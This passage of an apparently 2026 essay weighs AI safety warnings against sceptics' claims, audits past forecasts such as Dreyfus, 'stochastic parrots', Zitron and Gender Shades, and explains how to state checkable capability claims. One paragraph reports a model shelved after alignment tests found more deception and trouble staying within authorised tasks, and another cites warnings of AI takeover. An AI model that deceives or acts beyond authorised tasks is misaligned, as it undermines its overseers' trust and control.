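- Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon as a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, and defended him against false claims about his career and politics. But belief isn't expertise, and Marcus had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to actually doing it. In his view, a decade of such talk has mainly helped the companies raise money.
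- Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to the idea that people who build a technology must know best what it will do to the world. He argued that the industry had trained the public for years to respond with awe.
- Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote in The Intercept that a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.
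- Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), put the warning next to the Mayan calendar's supposed prophecy for 2012 and argued that companies should regulate themselves.

The suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing doesn't fit Coxon well. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he left the industry and his Anthropic shares had not vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises. The suspicion applies better to the companies, which warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster. Stanciuc calls this a trap, since each company believes that stopping would give the lead to somebody less careful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff are often worried about progress that nobody else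 can observe. Outsiders can't check that progress, so they can't distinguish the staff's warnings from a sales pitch.

Hyden's comparison is weak because anyone alive to read a list of past predictions of human extinction will find only failed ones. The year 2000 problem, which involved identifiable faults and costly repairs, would have been a closer match. Marcus's question about the steps between superintelligence and extinction is harder to answer, and Hubinger's 10% estimate doesn't explain those steps. Waiting won't settle the matter soon either, because a single non-event is weak evidence against a 10% forecast. Someone who thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right should still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance after ten years without a catastrophe. Coxon took a greater risk with his reputation when he said that by the end of 2027 "things could be out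 of control already", though the word "could" makes his prediction hard to prove wrong.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports that security specialists took a middle position, arguing that incidents already on record justified tighter oversight and that panic would not help. Amodei published an essay saying that the industry must slow its models' improvement, and several other chief executives agreed that they should do more about safety. Politicians disagreed sharply. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules, while President Trump called the whole thing "a hoax". By November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom the US government appointed head of safety at its AI Safety Institute in 2024, was warning that AI systems might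 take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause.

### Did exaggeration cost them influence?

In *Powerless Predictions* (May 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht asks why a community so good at predicting AI progress kept losing political fights. He lists four developments that AI safety advocates failed to foresee. Growing economic use of AI turned France against the international safety summits. Alignment with one political party led to the repeal of Biden's order on AI. Compute thresholds became less precise, which contributed to the veto of SB 1047. Developers also had good commercial reasons to make their models fairly resistant to misuse, so the advocates' warnings about near-term harms proved exaggerated and they lost credibility.

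The last point is plausible. Leicht describes one way it could happen, in which advocates try to restrict open models above a certain level, somebody releases such a model and little happens, and the next proposal fares worse. But he names no official who changed his mind for this reason, and the order of events mostly suggests another explanation.

The federal setbacks began with a change of government, not a failed forecast. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump repealed the order on his first day in office. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

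Industry lobbying is the strongest rival explanation for Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in California. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, so party loyalty can't explain the veto. Leicht's point about thresholds matches Newsom's stated reason, but it is less convincing because he signed a law with the same threshold a year later. The main difference between the two bills was the burden on companies.

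The best evidence for a loss of credibility comes after these defeats. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that in August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because five American companies were competing closely and no single system had taken all the power. Krishnan's anger about *AI 2027* followed that winter. Both men were using apparent forecasting errors to defend a policy that the administration had adopted months before. Sacks also made arguments that didn't involve forecasts. In November he blamed public dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). By January, according to Fortune (2026), he was equating calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance.

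The biological warnings would be the obvious candidates for Leicht's exaggerated harms, but the Trump administration was more receptive to them than to the other warnings. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening orders of synthetic DNA and testing the most advanced models for national security risks. The administration would probably not have kept those measures if it had stopped believing AI safety researchers about near-term misuse. Exaggeration probably gave opponents a useful argument and made some listeners more doubtful, but a change of government and industry pressure are enough to explain the main defeats.

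### Influence in 2026

AI safety researchers have gained the most influence inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other outside organisations, which may publish independently but must let OpenAI remove confidential information. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out of this kind of access, changed the best-known forecasts in the field within days.

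Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it had fallen short in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Critics had laughed when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because of what people might do with it, but GPT-6.1 Astra was far more capable and was held back because of its own behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

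Companies made these decisions and can reverse them, though they have their own reasons to want reliable products and credible outside approval. The law binds them more firmly but requires less of them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and he again dismissed new guardrails after Coxon's resignation. Hyden thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to advance.

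The public is closer to the researchers' view than the White House is. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. But people can hold that view without having heard of Hubinger or believing him. Axios noted that, until September, the backlash against AI was mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

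## AI ethics researchers, sceptics and their doubts

AI ethics researchers study the harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, bad working conditions and the concentration of power. Many of them also doubt that AI systems can do what their makers say, as do sceptics with other interests. Either claim can be true without the other, though people often treat them as one position. Face recognition can get an innocent person arrested when it makes a mistake, but even a system that never made mistakes could help a government track everyone at a protest.

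### Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made claims only about AI's abilities. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He also checked Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the chess program Simon had helped write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could "play even amateur chess".

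Dreyfus's explanation was that programs of the time followed explicit rules, so a programmer had to define a word like "danger" before a machine could use it. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether either side can force a mate, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A full definition would therefore be circular, and a simple one would make the machine play badly. A human player gets by with a vague idea of danger and makes it precise only when a move requires it. Dreyfus concluded that checkers was within reach of digital computers, but that real progress in chess, everyday language and the recognition of varied patterns would need machines "of an entirely different sort". In those areas, he thought "the boundary is near".

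In 1967 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. An AI newsletter printed the game alongside his earlier line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had described the situation in 1965 and predicted nothing, which is true of that sentence. But Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether he would have written it had he known a strong program was about to appear. If Greenblatt's program was a real advance, Dreyfus had put the limit of what programs could do in the wrong place, and if it wasn't, that limit was beyond the ability of most human players.

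Papert also objected that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about something that comes in degrees, and that he ignored the size of computers. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position and a checkers player about seven, so looking six moves ahead means about 729 million sequences in chess and 118,000 in checkers. Faster machines and better ways of discarding bad moves can reduce this difference.

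Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer to become world chess champion passed in 1967, with no computer close to the title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus had been right to doubt Simon's deadline but wrong about chess.

Dreyfus's wider argument held up better. Hand-written rules proved a poor way to handle language and vision, and researchers succeeded with neural networks, which learn from examples. "I figure I won and it's over," he said in 2007. But those networks run on ordinary digital computers, which he had ruled out. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) continues his argument in a different form. It grants that deep learning avoids the problems of hand-written rules, but objects that a network treats relevance as a distance between numbers, whereas people find things relevant because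 they care about them. In this form, the argument no longer predicts what a machine will fail to do, so no chess match or exam could refute it.

Dreyfus had little influence on the researchers he criticised. He recalled that AI colleagues at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. The historian Daniel Crevier thinks researchers might have acted on his better points much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

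### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) raised the best-known modern doubt about language models in a paper about their harms, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that ever larger models cost a great deal of money and energy, absorb prejudices from unexamined text, and write fluently enough to mislead people. Their advice, which does not depend on the models being weak, was to weigh those costs first, document training data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, and look for research directions other than size.

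The same paper also described a language model as a system that strings words together according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, so a stochastic parrot repeats bits of language in likely combinations.

Google asked its employees to withdraw the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 in a dispute over the request. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later. The dispute made the paper famous, and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many people used "stochastic parrot" to mean that chatbots could only repeat what they had read. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked that December, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

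A machine can get the right answer without understanding it, as a pocket calculator does. Some experiments also suggest that predicting text can teach a model more than word patterns. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. One simple game can't show that a chatbot understands people, and critics point out that models often pass tests by using accidental patterns in the questions.

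In March 2026 Mitchell published a post called *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and critic of the industry, reports in his review of the year, *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, that she clarified that ChatGPT and Claude were never stochastic parrots. She still thinks language models are missing something, because they learn from descriptions of people's experiences without having the experiences. A model can produce text about how much it loves camping although it has never camped. Salvaggio blames the ridicule of the phrase on bad-faith readers who confuse a precise passage in an academic paper with Emily Bender's wider campaign against AI hype. He had already written in *on flocks* that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing AI agents.

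Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has conceded less. In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". She argues that people make sense of any text, including text written by a machine, by imagining a mind behind it. Test scores don't persuade her that models reason, because a benchmark is a finite set of questions and nobody has a theory of how the systems get their answers. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems don't reason or create.

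Because the same article also covers poorly paid data workers, automated decisions that nobody answers for, and datasets that misrepresent Black people, a reader who rejects Bender's view of what the models can do may also dismiss her evidence about harm, which doesn't depend on that view. She writes that systems for chess, translation and answering questions are separate and "all purpose-built", but by 2026 a single general model could translate, write software and prove theorems.

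### Scoring the claims of inability

Some doubts about language models named a task and came with a date, so they can be scored.

| Date | Who and what | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Bender and Alexander Koller: completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" (language model) | OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error | Wrong when published |
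| January 2022 | Yann LeCun, then at Meta: even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 | Wrong within about a year |
| February 2024 | Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues: language models can't plan by themselves | That September the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a standard set of block-stacking problems | Right about the models tested, then overtaken |
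| March 2025 | Ivo Petrov and colleagues: leading models score under 5% on the proofs of the US Mathematical Olympiad | In July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the international one | Right about the models tested, then overtaken |
| March 2025 | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face: current methods will produce "yes-men on servers", not original scientists | AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026 | Mostly wrong |

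Sceptics' claims about every possible model held up worst, while their test results for particular models remained true of those models. Kambhampati's group themselves reported that o1-preview planned better than earlier models. They also found that its score fell to 52.8% when they disguised the names of the objects and actions, and to about 24% on problems that needed many more steps. They classed o1 as a "reasoning model", separate from the models they had said couldn't plan, which was defensible because OpenAI had trained it differently.

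In the autumn of 2025, sceptics were still right to doubt that AI models could produce original mathematics. That October an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and the executive deleted the post.

A year later, AI did produce real results. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even approximate answers are very hard to compute. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as did AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about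 the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the 1970s.

These proofs show that language models can produce original mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Wolf can still say that people posed all these questions, since part of his complaint was that models don't ask new ones. Bender can say that a valid proof doesn't show that its author understood it. But anyone who heard that the systems can't "reason or create" would not have expected these proofs.

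### What the sceptics got right

The 2021 paper's warning about fluent but misleading text held up well. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 a public database kept by legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases in which courts had dealt with invented material. Bender's article draws on a 2022 study by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who reviewed documented failures and found that AI products can fail because the task is impossible, the engineering is poor, the conditions of use differ from those in testing, or the seller misdescribes the product. Regulators often assume that a product works, but the study found that this assumption often lacks support.

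Sceptics' doubts about AI's economic returns have also held up so far. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, far below the forecasts of investment banks. AI has had no large effect on GDP yet, which fits his estimate, but most of the ten years remain, and he based the estimate on the tasks AI could do when he wrote.

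Adoption has been slow in many professions, as radiology showed, and some apparent automation has relied on hidden human work. Bender cites American self-driving cars that workers in Mexico steered remotely when necessary. She also describes translators who lost commissions and were then offered less money to correct machine output, though the work isn't correspondingly easier. This harm depends on clients finding the machine good enough to use, so the labour argument becomes more urgent as the systems improve.

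### An audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, one of the most quoted AI sceptics, runs a public relations firm, writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about the technology industry. He isn't a researcher, so his record can't be held against AI ethics researchers. The software engineer Dan Luu checked Zitron's predictions in 2026, and the audit is a useful example of how to score a commentator.

*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* begins with Luu's possible biases. Luu doesn't work for an AI company, owns shares in such companies mostly through index funds, and once failed an interview at an AI laboratory. Luu's earlier audit found that futurists who made optimistic predictions were mostly wrong too.

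Luu works through one example in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms such as Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts, by calendar year:

| Company | Revenue, 2023 to 2025 | Operating profit, 2023 to 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 (revenue, profit) |
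|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135bn to $201bn | $47bn to $83bn | 30%, 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn to $403bn | $84bn to $129bn | 23%, 30% |
| Microsoft | $228bn to $305bn | $101bn to $143bn | 18%, 19% |

Zitron gave no date, so Luu allows that Meta could technically be dying but not yet dead. The audit therefore also examines Zitron's reasons. His evidence for Facebook's decline was an outside company's estimate of visitors, while Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. He blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine, but even if he was right, YouTube and cloud computing could have kept the company growing. Luu points out that a fair audit has to look at both record and reasons, because a person can have a poor record with sensible reasons or be right every time for bad ones. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, describes the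 rest of the audit as "one wrong prediction after another".

The accounts refute the claim that these companies were running out of growth. They are weaker evidence about whether AI itself is profitable, because most of the money came from advertising, software and cloud services. Meta's early 2026 figures give some support to people who worry about the cost. By Luu's numbers, the company's operating profit fell from about 42% of revenue to 36% in a year.

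Luu thinks people cite Zitron mainly so they can say somebody has looked at the numbers. A critic who has a sound case about harm but relies on Zitron's forecasts also takes on his errors.

### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used the faces of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported the errors separately by sex and skin tone.

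Microsoft's product had an overall error rate of 6.3%, which sounds tolerable. But it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The overall figure depends on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women made up about 21% of these faces, but only 4.4% of those in a face benchmark that the US government had released. With that share, and the other groups in the same proportions as before, Microsoft's overall error would have been

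0.044 × 20.8% + 0.956 × 2.4% ≈ 3.2%,

so about half of it would have disappeared without any change to the product.

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products, along with two that the first audit hadn't covered, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
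| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved, and the two newcomers were about as bad as the others had been. Other pressures might explain part of the improvement, but the comparison makes the audit the most likely cause. Amazon correctly objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, and also argued that police should use a stricter setting. But in December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face matching and found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

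In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to the police until Congress passed a law. The protests over the police killing of George Floyd probably determined the timing of these decisions. The audit had given the companies and their critics a specific fault to argue about.

Regulators and courts later acted on errors that face recognition made in use. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Detroit agreed in 2024 to stop its police from arresting people on a face recognition match alone, because officers had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he didn't commit.

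Buolamwini and Gebru had claimed only that the products they named made errors, at rates they measured, on a set of faces they described, at a given time. When the products got better, the researchers published the improvement as a success. The same improvement would have undermined a general claim that computers can't recognise Black women.

### Did the mistakes cost them influence?

Some people think the mistaken dismissals damaged critics' credibility. They argue that someone who uses a chatbot for work every day and hears a critic call it a parrot will also doubt the critic's evidence about bias. This is plausible, because people trust a source less after it has been confidently wrong. The loss of trust would matter most for harms that outsiders can't check for themselves.

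Critics of AI answer that exaggerating its abilities also causes harm. Bender argues that companies do this to sell systems as nearly ready for many kinds of work, and that officials then hand over decisions for which somebody should be accountable. Salvaggio quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who asks why the industry seems more worried by Gebru's specific accusations than by people who predict extinction. Roy gives the familiar answer that talk of doom is good advertising. On this view, AI ethics researchers lose influence because their findings threaten profits, regardless of whether they judge the technology correctly.

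AI ethics researchers lost a great deal of influence in Washington in 2025. In April President Trump told federal agencies to stop, as far as possible, enforcing rules against practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Audits like *Gender Shades* are naturally suited to enforcing those rules, because they measure unequal results and can't show motive. In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to AI risk. In its December order against state AI laws, the administration singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and argued that the ban might force models to give false results.

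The administration objected to the idea that unequal results amount to discrimination, and none of these measures cited a sceptic's failed prediction as a reason. The administration would have objected just as much if every critic had forecast the 2026 proofs correctly.

Elsewhere, evidence of harm continued to shape the law:

- Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases, software that reads emotions at work or school, and most live face recognition by police in public places. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for other high-risk uses, including hiring.
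- In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants sue the software company Workday as a group, on the grounds that its screening tools disadvantaged them. Workday denies it.
- California's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025.
- Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. A Texas law that took effect the same day requires proof of intent.

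The laws in Illinois and California concern what a system did to job applicants, so a court can apply them without deciding whether a model reasons. An employer can't defend a biased tool by showing that a newer one can solve hard mathematical problems. The surviving protections suggest that evidence about harms can be enough to support a policy where legislators already accept the underlying principle of fairness. Researchers can't take all the credit, because civil rights groups, unions and the people affected also campaigned for such laws.

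The mistaken dismissals probably hurt critics more in debates about what AI can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address what the most advanced models might do, and a critic who thinks the models mostly imitate has little to offer legislators writing such laws. The same problem is growing in arguments over jobs, where someone who has said for years that AI doesn't work is badly placed to demand protection for the people it replaces.

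Critics can argue that AI concentrates power without taking a position on its abilities. Salvaggio writes that he was relieved by *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV issued in May 2026, because an institution had finally recognised AI as a means of consolidating power. The passage he quotes condemns "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak", an objection that applies whether or not AI can reason.

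## How to state a capability claim so that it can be checked

The findings of *Gender Shades* were specific, so they stayed true after the companies improved their products. Strauss promised cheap electricity without giving a date or a price. A speaker can usually supply such details in a few sentences.

### The parts of a checkable claim

METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can finish come close to being complete claims. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) examined in detail in March 2026, illustrates most of the parts of such a claim.

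| Part | What to state | Example: Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | The exact version, and when the result held | Opus 4.6, as of 20 March 2026 |
| Task and threshold | What the system must do, and how reliably | Complete software and research tasks half the time |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Usually eight attempts at each task |
| Result and margin of error | The figure and its range | About 12 hours of human work (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours) |
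| Conditions | Where the result applies | About 230 self-contained tasks, none longer than 30 hours |
| Probability and deadline | Needed for any forecast | None, because this is a measurement |
| What would count as wrong | The result that would refute the claim | A careful repeat of the tests gives a figure outside the interval |

Leaving out the threshold can change the message completely. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the length of task that a model completes with probability p is

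h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the length it completes half the time and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A β of about 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's figures for Opus 4.6. At 80% reliability the 12 hours then shrink to 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A headline could truthfully give either number.

The margin of error matters just as much. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's designers wrote in the note that "I really have no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The result depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's result dropped from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done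 very well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The critique objects to drawing conclusions about AGI dates, or about America and China, from 14 tasks. Readers can make that objection only if they know the number of tasks behind the headline figure.

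Stating the conditions under which a result holds keeps readers from applying it too widely. In its January note, METR says that the same method gives figures 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer.

A forecast also needs to name the source that will be used to settle it and say what happens if that source stops publishing. Some dangers are so far off that nobody can settle a forecast about them in time to learn from it. The US intelligence standards ask analysts to name indicators that would change their judgement. A researcher who expects AI to become dangerous by 2035 can do the same by saying what they expect it to be able to do by 2028.

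### Ability, use and effect

Claims about what a system can do, how many people will use it and what will change as a result need separate sentences, because different evidence bears on each. METR warned in a January note that a 12-hour result does not mean that people can hand over 12-hour jobs. Some work is worth automating only if the system is at least 98% reliable. Doubling the length of task a model can complete also doesn't double the amount of work it takes over, since its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

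Experts also disagree about how quickly people will adopt a technology, even when they agree about what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release, which suggests that companies adopt tools quickly once they see a gain. Other researchers think that organisations and regulators take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do.

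Separate probabilities for what a technology can do and how people will use it show where experts disagree. Suppose two experts each give an 8% chance of heavy job losses in a profession. The first gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do the work and, if it can, an 80% chance that employers will use it to cut staff. The second gives 80% and 10%. If a test then shows that AI can do the work, the first expert should raise the forecast of job losses to 80%, and the second only to 10%. An official who had heard only "8%" from both would not know why their forecasts now differed.

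### Forecast and advice

An expert who wants a government to act should give the probability in one sentence and the advice in another, with the cost-loss reasoning that connects them. Precautions rarely prevent all of a loss, so the reasoning should include how well they work. If a precaution costs C and prevents a share e of a loss L, it pays when the probability is higher than

C / (e × L).

A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it is meant to prevent is worth taking if the chance of that loss is at least 5% and the precaution always works. If it works only half the time, the chance must be at least 10%. So a minister can accept the forecast but dispute the cost, or accept both but doubt that the precaution works.

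The two largest international assessments of AI present evidence and largely leave it to others to recommend action. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI likewise presented evidence in July 2026, and it was the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reports. But the panel did not keep entirely to evidence. It warned in its press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That is an argument for acting early, but it includes no estimate of the downsides of needless action.

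### What "likely" means

Officials often receive a probability as a word instead of a number. American intelligence agencies and the IPCC both define these words, but differently. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets the agencies' scale, and the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the IPCC's.

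| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (US), virtually certain (IPCC) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (US), about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (US), exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A U.S. intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while the IPCC would call it only "likely". At 40%, the analyst would say "unlikely" and the IPCC "about as likely as not". The difference can change what a government should do. If a precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking against any danger the analyst calls "very unlikely", because the analyst uses that term only for chances of at least 5%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" could mean 8% or 0.1%,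 so a government couldn't tell from the term alone whether to take the precaution.

Readers without either scale decide for themselves what probability each word means. A CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found good agreement on "likely" and "probable", but none on "possible". The policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did. Experts who warn officials in words may therefore sound less worried than they are, whereas in 2005 experts sounded more worried about bird flu to the public than they were.

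Both scales also separate how probable an event is from how good the evidence is. We can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while a 50% chance that an untested model will pass an exam might be little more than a guess. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence language without explaining it, and according to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September prompted Congress to require that agencies express uncertainty properly. The American standards now forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* cites criticism that IPCC authors applied their version inconsistently and that the differences between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

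Giving a probability as a number avoids most of the ambiguity of a word such as "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range such as 90–95% to a word when there is enough information. If an institution requires the word, the number should appear in the same sentence, because few readers will look up the table that defines it.

### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a columnist wrote in March 2026 that "AI will replace software engineers next year". The sentence doesn't say which AI or how many engineers. "Replace" could mean that AI can do their work, that employers let it, or that fewer people have the job. A checkable version, with invented probabilities, might read:

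> In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours). There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2027 METR or another independent tester will report a model that completes 40-hour tasks four times in five. There is a 30% chance that by then at least three of the ten largest American software companies will say they let AI agents change their products without a person reviewing each change. There is a 5% chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will count at least 20% fewer employed software developers in 2027 than in 2026. These forecasts assume no government pauses AI development, and the first forecast lapses if nobody publishes such tests. The government should set up a retraining fund now, because it would cost about one fiftieth of the losses it would prevent and so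 is worth having if the chance of those losses is above 2%.

"Language models cannot do original mathematics" has the opposite fault, because "cannot" covers every model that anyone will ever build. In October 2025 a sceptic could have written the following, which also uses an invented test.

> As of 31 October 2025, we know of no language model that has proved a conjecture open for ten years or more without a person supplying the main idea. We gave three leading models, whose versions we list, eight attempts each at 20 open problems, with web search and a programming tool. Two mathematicians checked the answers and found no new proof. A model's true success rate on such problems could still be as high as 14%. There is a 50% chance that by 31 December 2026 a model will prove a conjecture open for ten years or more, and a 5% chance that one will solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Either result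 counts only if independent mathematicians or a proof checker confirm it.

If a model fails all 20 problems, the margin of error on its score of 0% extends to about 14%, because a model that could solve 14% of such problems would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Both of the sceptic's forecasts came true when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The columnist's deadline is still a year away, so the table assumes that AI passes the 40-hour test by the end of 2027, but that companies still review its changes and the number of developers doesn't fall by a fifth. In the table, "will" counts as 100% and "cannot" as 0%. Each score is the squared error used to calculate the Brier score, and lower is better.

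| Forecast | Did it happen? | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour software tasks at 80% reliability | Yes (supposed) | 100%: 0.00 | 40%: 0.36 |
| Companies drop human review | No (supposed) | 100%: 1.00 | 30%: 0.09 |
| 20% fewer software developers | No (supposed) | 100%: 1.00 | 5%: 0.00 |
| **Brier score, software engineers** | | **0.67** | **0.15** |
| Proof of a conjecture open for ten years | Yes | 0%: 1.00 | 50%: 0.25 |
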